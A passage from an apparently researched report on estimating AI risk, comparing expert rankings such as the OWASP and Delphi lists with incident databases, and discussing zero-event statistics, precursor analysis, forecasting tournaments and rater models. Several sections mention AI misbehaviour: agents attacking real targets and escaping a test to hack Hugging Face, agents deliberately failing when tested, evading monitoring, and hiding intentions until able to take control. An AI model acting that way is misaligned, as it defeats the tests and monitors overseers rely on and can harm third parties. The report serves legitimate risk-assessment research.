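The reviewer's labels were also not fully independent of the models'. The reviewer disagreed with the models in 75% of cases when working from the text alone, but overruled them in only 46% (553 of 1,200) after seeing their votes. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer in at least 29% of cases. Some of those switches probably corrected mistakes, but they also make the labels a less independent test of the models. The models reproduced only 26% of the labels on a separate set of 46 incidents that another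 OWASP group compiled.

### How closely the rankings agree

Lambros and Wilson could compare 17 of the 20 risks. The two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Weighted kappa is like Cohen's kappa but counts similar ranks as partial agreement, so ranking a risk 3rd instead of 4th lowers kappa much less than ranking it 3rd instead of 17th.

That interval is compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement. The study therefore found no clear agreement between expert rankings and the incident record, but it doesn't show that they disagree overall. A more definite answer would have been hard to get with only 17 risks, because two random orderings of 17 items have a rank correlation of at least 0.2 about a fifth of the time.

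The individual risks are more informative. Sensitive information disclosure was near the top of both rankings, and three of the less prominent candidates were near the bottom of both. These five risks differed most:

| Risk | Expert rank (90% interval) | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in a model's input) | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation (false or misleading output) | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
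| Persistent memory poisoning (planting harmful content in what an assistant remembers) | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Tool interface exploitation (attacks through a model's connections to other software) | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponised abuse (using AI to attack or deceive people) | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The two intervals overlap for the last three risks, so the data don't rule out similar ranks for them. For each of the five risks, Lambros and Wilson still estimate a probability of more than 83% that the two rankings place it in different thirds of the list. The probability for misinformation is 99%.

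### Explaining the mismatches

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection causes few recorded incidents because developers understand it well and defend against it. Experts may still rank it first because so many applications are open to attack. If so, the two rankings don't conflict, because the experts are judging the damage it could do if defences failed, while the incident count includes only the attacks that get through. A low count would then be a reason to keep the defences rather than spend the money elsewhere.

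The study can't test this explanation because it has no data on how many attacks companies blocked. How incidents are classified could also produce a low count. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while several other categories describe results. If a hidden instruction makes a chatbot leak customer records, the incident could count as prompt injection or as sensitive information disclosure, which ranks near the top by number of incidents. Lambros and Wilson found that the models had difficulty distinguishing prompt injection from the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, because many real incidents involve both.

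A third possibility is that prompt injection is rarely recorded in the databases. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, usually with a version number and often with a fix. A weakness that affects language models in general is harder to record that way. A company that stops an attack on its own online service may also have no reason to publish a report of it.

Misinformation has the opposite mismatch, partly because the experts were voting on security risks in applications, and a deepfake of a politician can do a lot of harm without exploiting a flaw in an application. The category is also broad and overlaps with others. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, as weaponised abuse, or as the use of images or sound to bypass safety filters, and human reviewers also found these categories hard to tell apart.

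A category's breadth directly affects its incident count. Splitting a category of 900 incidents into three equal parts would leave 300 in each and lower their ranks, even though the same people were harmed. An expert's view of each part's importance need not change in the same way. Misinformation's second place also depends on the AIAAIC incidents, for which nobody measured precision.

Lambros and Wilson similarly attribute the 863 incidents labelled as weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation, but this can't explain most of them. Only 342 of the labelled incidents came from AIAAIC, so at least 521 of the 863 came from the software databases, which rarely describe deepfakes. Many of these may have been misclassified.

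Memory poisoning and tool exploitation, the two new kinds of attack, have almost no recorded incidents. Lambros and Wilson argue that the public record hasn't caught up with them yet. That is plausible, since both attacks depend on assistants that store memories or connect to other software. But the gap would also appear if experts had overreacted to threats they had recently read about, a bias that Lambros and Wilson acknowledge is common in expert votes. If these attacks stay rare while the features they exploit become common and poorly defended, the experts were probably too worried.

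### How the list blends votes and incidents

The working group's 2026 ranking weights the expert vote at 0.75 and the incident data at 0.25. To put the two on the same scale, the method measures how many standard deviations each risk is above or below the average. A risk 2 standard deviations above average in the vote and 1 below average in the incidents scores 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1, or 1.25. A risk 1 above average in the vote and 1.5 above in the incidents scores 1.125 and ranks just below it.

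Lambros and Wilson repeat this calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values for the votes and the incident rates, which shows how much each risk's position could change. They rank three risks by the vote alone because they can't tell from the data how many of those risks' incidents the models missed.

They give several reasons for giving the experts' vote more weight than the incident data. The list is meant to express a consensus among practitioners. The incident data include only what reaches public databases, leave out some kinds of incident more than others, and match the experts' rankings only weakly. With a quarter of the weight, the data can still move a risk substantially when they differ greatly from the vote, but they can't overturn the consensus.

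The weak agreement between the two rankings is a poor reason to favour the vote, because it doesn't show which ranking is less accurate. If both rankings measure the same thing and their errors are independent, weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incident data are ideal when the error variance of the incident data is three times that of the vote. Nobody has measured the error in the vote, so the weights are a judgement.

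In the blended ranking, prompt injection had a 99% chance of being in the top three, and sensitive information disclosure had a 95% chance. Misinformation, which ranked second by incidents, reached the top five in fewer than 5% of the repeated calculations. OWASP published its official list in August 2026, after Lambros and Wilson had run their analysis. The list has broadly the same order, with misinformation among the last four.

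The working group's decision about which risks could appear on the published list affected the new attacks more than the weights did. The group left out all six new candidates, including memory poisoning, which the experts had ranked fourth out of 20. Lambros and Wilson say that a low weight on incidents lets expert judgement lead on emerging threats, but the experts' concern about memory poisoning didn't get it a separate entry.

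### What "robust" means here

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is "robust", but their robustness tests were of the incident ranking. They had four language models relabel a set of incidents, and decided in advance that a model had to beat the existing classifier's balanced accuracy to be chosen over it. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The existing classifier scored 0.863, and the best of the four models scored 0.744. The existing classifier's ranking also had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking based on the reviewer's labels, and none of the four models did clearly better.

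These results suggest that the order of the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which of these classifiers labels the incidents. They don't show whether the experts are right, because the experts' votes don't depend on the classifier. If anything, the stable incident ranking makes it harder to attribute its mismatches with the expert ranking to labelling errors.

The test was also less demanding than it sounds. Three of the four challenger models had also voted on the original labels, and all four were released in 2024 or 2025. The reviewer who produced the answer key had seen the original models' votes before making final decisions. Lambros and Wilson call their work exploratory and want a second, independent reviewer to check the labels. That check would make the classification more trustworthy, but it wouldn't add unreported incidents.

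### The Delphi ranking and two incident databases

The MIT Delphi study covers a much wider range of risks than the OWASP vote, and researchers have sorted two incident databases into the categories it uses. Zhang and colleagues sorted RiskNet, their collection of more than 54,000 incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025.

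The table compares their figures with the five risks the Delphi panel rated most severe. Some entries are upper limits because the published figures give only the most common categories or the total for a broader group.

| Risk | In the Delphi top five? | Share of RiskNet | Share of AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Under 6% | Under 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | Under 6% | Under 5% |
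| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 18% | Under 2% |
| Power centralisation | Yes | Under 6% | Under 5% |
| False information | Yes | 11% | Under 14% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | No | 20% | 12–24% |
| Fraud and scams | No | 12% | 15% |

Two of the panel's top five categories, one covering weapons and cyberattacks and the other false information, are among the six most common in RiskNet. This overlap is little more than chance would produce, since five categories picked at random from the 24 would include at least two of those six about 37% of the time.

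The two databases also disagree. Weapons and cyberattacks make up 18% of RiskNet but less than 2% of the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxic content make up 27% of the AI Incident Database and at most 18% of RiskNet. An expert panel's ranking could therefore match one database fairly well and the other badly. The databases cover different periods and draw on different news sources, and RiskNet's labels contain many errors. The model that assigned its categories had an F1 score of only 0.58 out of 1 on a test set (F1 combines precision and recall).

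Much of the mismatch with the Delphi ranking is unsurprising, because the panel rated severity and the databases count events. Experts can know exactly how often product failures happen and still rank them low.

Some of the panel's categories are also conditions that lead to harm, which a database is unlikely to record as separate events. When competition pushes a company to release an unsafe product, the resulting accident will probably count as a lack of robustness. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues separate dangerous capabilities, meaning the danger in what a system is able to do, from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. When a criminal uses a model's hacking ability, the incident may appear under cyberattacks instead. A small number of entries for dangerous capabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts were wrong to worry about them.

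Slow changes, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, are also hard to capture in a database. Rao and colleagues point out that such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and less likely to make the news. The databases would therefore contain few examples whether or not the experts were right, so the counts can't show whether they are.

The panel and RiskNet seem to agree on false information, which is in the panel's top five and is the fourth most common category in RiskNet. The OWASP experts ranked misinformation only 13th out of 20, but the two panels were judging different things. MIT defines false information as something AI systems spread inadvertently and puts deliberate disinformation in a separate category, while the incidents behind OWASP's category included many deliberate deepfakes. The OWASP voters were also thinking about the security of applications,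 not about harm to society.

The Delphi panel's answers about their main concerns are slightly easier to check against a database. Asked which risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030, 27% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% chose power centralisation and 22% chose disinformation and influence. Fraud wasn't among the five most common choices, although it accounts for a large share of both databases. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because they may have been more concerned about rarer but worse harms. A fairer test would be to have them predict how many incidents of each type a particular database will add in the following year, under fixed inclusion rules.

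### What developers and companies mention

Developers also describe AI risks in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Rao and colleagues studied nearly 460,000 of these cards. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers compared the risks that developers mentioned with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with the AI Incident Database.

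Bias and toxic content made up 44% of developers' mentions but 27% of incidents. Deliberate misuse, including fraud, made up 22% of incidents, compared with 4% of developers' mentions and 17% of the risks in the frameworks. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in the frameworks but 4% of incidents.

Rao and colleagues call researchers forward-looking when they mention a harm more often than it appears in the database, as with social and economic harms, but see a blind spot when researchers mention a harm less often, as with fraud. Both interpretations may be right, but the proportions alone aren't enough to establish either. A framework can list fraud once and four kinds of social harm without implying that fraud is a quarter as important. The developers' figures also include copied text, so one widely reused warning can count thousands of times.

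The evidence for a blind spot is stronger for developers than for researchers, because the gap is much larger and fraud is already common. But a model card describes one particular model, and its developer may have little idea how other people will use it. Rao and colleagues found one card warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces". That warning describes the feature that makes deepfake scams possible but doesn't mention scams.

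Companies' financial filings have a different bias, towards risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. They did not disclose power centralisation, one of the Delphi panel's top five risks, for 38 of the 40 incidents involving it.

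A company that lists many risks in its filings will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. Earlier filings would have matched 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society by chance. They actually matched 62% and 1%, so chance can't explain why companies so rarely disclosed the social harms. The legal focus on investors is a likelier explanation, though the researchers couldn't observe what each incident cost the company.

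The filings leave out many important companies, since 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection didn't involve any company registered with the US regulator. Companies that did file rarely changed their disclosures after an incident. In 1,049 cases, the company hadn't disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident, and it disclosed that risk afterwards in only 99 of them (9%).

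## What can be known about a catastrophe that has not happened?

No AI system has yet killed a million people. The years without such a disaster are evidence about the risk, as are near misses and forecasters' track records, but this evidence is compatible with a very wide range of estimates.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

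(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. By this rule, after 300 operations with no deaths, the true death rate could still be as high as 1%.

The approximation works well when n is above 30. For ten years without a catastrophe, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. Ten such years are therefore compatible with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe every year. The bound would fall below 1% only after 299 years without one.

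The absence of a catastrophe so far also does little to settle disputes between experts. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. If that had been the true risk in each of the past two five-year periods, the chance of a decade without catastrophe would still have been 62% (0.785²). With a true risk of 2% per period, it would have been 96%, so the absence of a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by only about 1.6 to 1.

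The upper bound differs from the best estimate, which depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions when no events have occurred. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand, gives 1/(n + 2) after n years without an event, or 8.3% a year after ten. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" starting point, gives 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such neutral assumptions can conflict, and recommends stating real prior knowledge because "it is better to be candid than conservative". An estimate from a record with no events therefore includes some expert judgement, even if the analyst doesn't say so.

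### Old evidence about new systems

The formula assumes that p is constant, which is hard to defend for AI. The chatbots of 2017 almost certainly couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so the absence of one that year is very little evidence about the systems of 2026. If the hazard had doubled every year for a decade, ten years without a catastrophe would provide about as much evidence as two years at the latest level. The bound on the latest year's probability would then be 78% instead of 26%.

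*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long agreements to restrain AI can last, also assumes a changing hazard, one that rises with the capability of AI systems and how fast it grows, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The model's 75% chance of catastrophe under unrestrained development follows from how its authors set these quantities, so it illustrates their assumptions but is not evidence for them.

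Engineers have a milder version of this problem with self-driving cars. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through the winter without a failure and will now drive in summer with the same software. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, then under the most cautious assumptions compatible with that belief, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't show whether summer is as safe. A new AI model is usually a much bigger change than a new season, and people often disagree about whether it is more dangerous than the last one.

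Developers can respond by releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such method, where early limits on use contain the risk while safe operation builds confidence. Staged release should work for faults that appear in proportion to use, but it offers less protection against a danger that appears only once a system reaches a certain level of capability.

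### Testing a disaster one step at a time

Testers can get more evidence by dividing a dangerous task into steps. To find out whether an AI agent could set up its own infrastructure, for example, they can start it at the beginning of each step and let it try several times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) calculates what testers can conclude if every attempt fails. The answer depends on how much progress an agent would lose after a real-world failure.

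If an agent has a 1% chance of passing each step of a four-step task, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts at individual steps depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and the chance is 1.8%.

The same test results therefore support very different claims, depending on how much progress a failure erases. Ten failures in ten tests at each of four steps are enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completion is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only ten attempts if they erase none. Real agents can keep some progress. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise, one agent left instructions that later agents found and used.

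The certificate also requires that the agent never does better at a step in the real world than it did in the test, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption", and their tests can't check it. An agent would violate this assumption if it deliberately failed when it suspected it was being tested.

### Near misses in reactors and aircraft

Industries with rare disasters also study accident precursors. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines these as events that must occur for a particular kind of accident to happen, but that haven't yet led to one. *Flirting with Disaster*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives examples that people noticed too late. Burst tyres had punctured Concorde's fuel tanks on five flights before the fatal crash in 2000. Two years before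 the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another American plant narrowly avoided a similar one.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to analyse precursors in the summer of 1979. Analysts calculate how likely each event was to end in damage to the reactor core, or how much it raised that probability, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. For example, a backup generator might be broken for three months. If the plant has a 1% chance of losing outside power in that time, and the remaining safeguards would then fail once in 1,000 times, the fault adds nearly 1 in 100,000 to the risk of core damage. The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million, and its precursors for 2024 include several failed diesel generators.

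An older annual report from the NRC counted 138 precursors over a decade. At the time, the last "significant" precursor, meaning one with a core damage probability of at least 1 in 1,000, had occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. These probabilities are much more informative than a statement that no reactor melted down. If ten events in one year each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage, the expected number of such accidents that year was 0.01, and analysts can track that number over time.

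The calculation multiplies the number of precursors by the probability that each leads to disaster. Analysts can count the precursors. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability with a model of the plant, because they know which pumps, valves and generators keep a fault from damaging the core, and roughly how often each fails.

Simply counting near misses requires the stronger assumption that only chance separates near accidents from accidents. The National Academy of Engineering traces this assumption to a 1931 work by Heinrich. It is plausible for two aircraft that nearly collide, but less plausible when minor and major accidents have different causes. A chemical plant could halve the number of workers who slip on wet floors without making an explosion any less likely.

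Hindsight also makes precursors look more useful than they are. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, points out that it is easy to insist after a disaster that someone should have taken the problem seriously. A list of warnings that preceded famous disasters can't show how often similar warnings were followed by no disaster. The NRC's programme largely avoids this bias because it scores events whether or not an accident followed.

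### Which AI events could serve as precursors?

Several AI incidents in 2026 resemble steps towards a loss of control. Agents in the UK exercise attacked real targets outside the test, and OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Other possible precursors to a catastrophe include theft of a model's weights, attempts by a model to evade monitoring, and serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon.

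Analysts could count precursor events, but they have no tested model of what else would have to go wrong for one to lead to a catastrophe. With 20 precursors a year, the annual risk would be about 0.02% if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and about 2% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. Experts who disagree about the risk of catastrophe would probably disagree about this probability too, so counting precursors would not settle their disagreement.

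Investigators could still rank events by how many safeguards remained and how the problem was discovered. An attack that a monitor stopped within seconds is less worrying than one that the victim discovered by luck. Investigators would also need to account for the setting. AISI had switched off some safeguards, so its exercise showed what the agents would attempt, but not whether those safeguards would have stopped them.

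A more basic objection is that a new kind of failure might have no precursors. Precursor analysis starts from a known accident scenario, so analysts can't use it to score steps towards a disaster nobody has imagined. Even a familiar scenario might give no warning. A system able to take control might also be able to hide its intentions until it could succeed, or the dangerous ability might first appear in the model that causes the disaster.

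An absence of warnings would be reassuring only to the extent that catastrophes are likely to produce warnings first. If the risk were 5%, and four-fifths of it came from scenarios with visible warnings, a complete absence of warnings would reduce it to about 1%. Better monitoring couldn't reduce it further, because the remaining scenarios produce no visible warnings. AI doesn't offer even this limited reassurance, since events that look like warnings have already occurred.

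### A tournament on human extinction

When neither disasters nor precursors provide an answer, researchers can ask people with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions of rare and distant events, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 80 experts took part alongside 89 "superforecasters", people known for accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

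The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. According to Hadshar's summary of the AI results, participants could win prizes for explaining their forecasts well in writing. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully without having to wait until as late as 2100 to be paid. But they can score well by predicting opinions that could all be wrong.

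These were the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
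| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and the choice of experts may explain some of the gap between them and the superforecasters. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers quoted the full report's finding that 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

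Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Much of the remaining dispute concerned what such systems could do and what people would let them do. Some participants doubted that an AI could reach everyone,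 even in very remote places, or would bother to try. Others expected people to hand over critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so:

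| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. They are therefore much weaker evidence for the experts' forecasts than four independent tests would be, for which the odds in the forecasts' favour would multiply to about 65 to 1.

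Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance.

### What the newest panel expects

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). At least one of the panel's forecasts already looks too low. In 2025 the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

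The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the panel's most recent forecasts of catastrophe, made in May and June 2026. It uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The panellists broadly agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a catastrophe on this scale.

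The superforecasters are sceptical about larger disasters, but they give the highest estimate of the three groups for smaller ones. They give a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

Both groups of forecasters estimated that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62% probability for 2050, this implies a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5% by 2030, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. The Delphi definition also covered political catastrophes, and its figure is a mean rather than a median. Even with these differences, it seems unlikely that both panels are well calibrated.

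### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

One reason to give more weight to people with strong forecasting records is that someone whose 90% predictions come true only 60% of the time is unlikely to become reliable when asked about 2100. Knowledge of AI could help too. If rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely, as the 2026 panel's figures for 2050 and 2100 imply, people who underestimated progress have probably underestimated the risk. Correcting for this might not close the gap between superforecasters and experts. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction to 1% when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, which was still half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

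The experts' better performance on AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological change. On climate technology, this tendency made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The climate and AI experts were not necessarily the same people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

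The most direct evidence is that forecasters' short-range accuracy didn't predict their views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Skill may still matter for long-range questions, since 38 questions measure it imprecisely, but these results don't support a claim that the better forecasters sided with the experts or with the sceptics.

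Asking more short-range questions may not help much if the most and least worried forecasters give the same answers. In the tournament, these two groups agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to the report's summary. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. But a rational person could also expect ordinary progress until 2030 and great danger once AI surpasses humans.

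Forecasts of very low probabilities are hard to test for the same mathematical reason that a clean record is hard to interpret. For example, one forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 38 independent events, and another might give 0.1%. The chance that none of the events happens is 68% if the first forecaster is right and 96% if the second is. If none happened, that would be little evidence of which forecaster was right, even though one estimate is ten times the other. The success of the "nothing changes" rule also calls for caution, because anyone following it would predict no catastrophe every year until one occurred.

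A forecaster's record on short-range questions can be a good reason to ignore a careless forecaster, but it is a poor basis for choosing between estimates of 0.38% and 3% for the probability of extinction by 2100.

### What an unverifiable probability can still do

A forecast of catastrophe can record what a person thinks and why, even if nobody can check the probability. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance and argues that companies will give AI control of critical systems, other people can watch whether companies do so. If the forecaster later changes the number, readers can see which event or argument led to the change.

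Numerical estimates also reveal disagreements that vague wording hides. Two people may both call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other means 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people on opposite sides of the debate. The worried group estimated a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics estimated 0.12%. The two groups could then look for specific questions that divided them.

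A rough range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and experts put it at 12%. If the damage is valued at only $10 trillion, which is far too low for the deaths of 10% of humanity, a safeguard that halved the risk would be worth about $107 billion by the superforecasters' estimate and $600 billion by the experts' (without discounting for the delay before the harm occurs). Both groups should support such a safeguard if it costs $50 billion, but at $300 billion the decision depends on whose estimate is right. Similarly, when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

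Any safeguard that slows AI would also delay its benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. A decision-maker who considers only the possible catastrophe would therefore overstate the case for delay.

Conditional forecasts can also suggest when to tighten precautions. In a separate study of biological risks by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk, which rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. A government can't verify either percentage, but it can test models for those capabilities and could commit in advance to stronger controls once a model has them.

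## How can expert judgement and incident data be combined?

Researchers can correct some of the errors in expert ratings and incident counts before combining the two. For ratings, they can estimate how strict and accurate each expert is. For counts, they can estimate how much people use a system and how much of the harm gets reported.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

V-Dem asks its country experts to rate freedom from political killings on a five-point scale. "Mostly respected" means a few isolated killings, and "somewhat respected" means occasional ones. Two experts who know the same facts can choose different answers because they disagree about whether the killings are isolated or occasional.

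Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that all raters can score, help to reveal differences in how strictly raters grade. Suppose two reviewers read the same page about an imaginary AI company, and one gives it a B while the other gives it a D. They had identical evidence, so the second reviewer is probably stricter. Researchers can allow for this when they compare the two reviewers' grades for real companies.

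V-Dem introduced 116 vignettes covering 31 questions in its 2015–16 survey, and has since written them for nearly every question its experts answer. It needs them because most of its experts rate only one country. If Norwegian specialists rate only Norway and Turkish specialists rate only Turkey, a gap between the scores could reflect differences between the governments or between the experts. About 12% of the experts also rate another country over a long period, which helps separate the two. V-Dem has found that domestic experts tend to judge more harshly than foreign ones.

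Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project turns the ratings into scores. They assume that an expert perceives a country's true position with some error, then converts that perception into an answer using personal thresholds:

probability of an answer = F((upper threshold − true value) / σ) − F((lower threshold − true value) / σ)

F is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the expert's typical error. Say a country's true value is 1.0, and an expert answers "mostly respected" whenever the perceived value is between 0.5 and 1.5. If this expert's typical error is 0.5, they give that answer 68% of the time. A stricter expert with the same typical error, who reserves the answer for values between 1.0 and 2.0, gives it 48% of the time and a lower answer half the time. An expert with the original thresholds but a typical error of 1.0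 gives it 38% of the time. The model uses the actual answers to estimate the true values, thresholds and errors together, and experts with smaller estimated errors have more influence on the score.

When all the raters of a northern European country give it the same top score every year for decades, the model also treats the whole period as one observation. Counting each year separately would make the raters look extremely reliable on the basis of what may have been a single judgement.

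Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) tested this kind of model in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* by simulating experts with known errors. The models recovered the true values better than simple averages did when experts differed in strictness and reliability, and about as well when they didn't. In further simulations in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021), the best models matched the average when expert error was low and beat it when error was high. Using such a model therefore carries little risk, provided there are enough overlapping ratings to estimate it.

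The simulations don't show that real experts are right. In the 2017 study, the "true" values were averages of real experts' ratings, so an error shared by all the experts would have been counted as true. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that shared errors are hard to fix afterwards. Like the World Bank's governance indicators, the model gives more influence to raters who agree with the others, which can make shared errors worse.

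Checking V-Dem's scores against other indices helps only a little. Its index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.85 with the Polity index and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights scores, but those measures also rest on judgement and may share the same errors.

### When vignettes fail

Vignettes depend on two assumptions. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains them for surveys where people rate their own health. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the invented case in the same way. The second, response consistency, is that people judge the invented case by the same standards as the real one. A conscientious person might hold their own health to a higher standard than a stranger's, which would violate the second assumption.

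Researchers can test both assumptions where they have objective measurements. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* did so for mobility and cognition among older adults in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed when the researchers compared countries, although people within some countries understood the vignettes the same way. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, also say that the assumptions often fail and that vignettes make surveys longer. Experts may interpret written cases more consistently than the general public, but that needs testing too.

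For AI companies, response consistency is the bigger worry. An imaginary company has no reputation, so a reviewer might grade it only on the evidence and still give a famous company the benefit of the doubt. Vignettes would correct for that reviewer's general strictness but not for this halo effect. Detecting it would require a different experiment, such as having reviewers grade real companies with the names removed.

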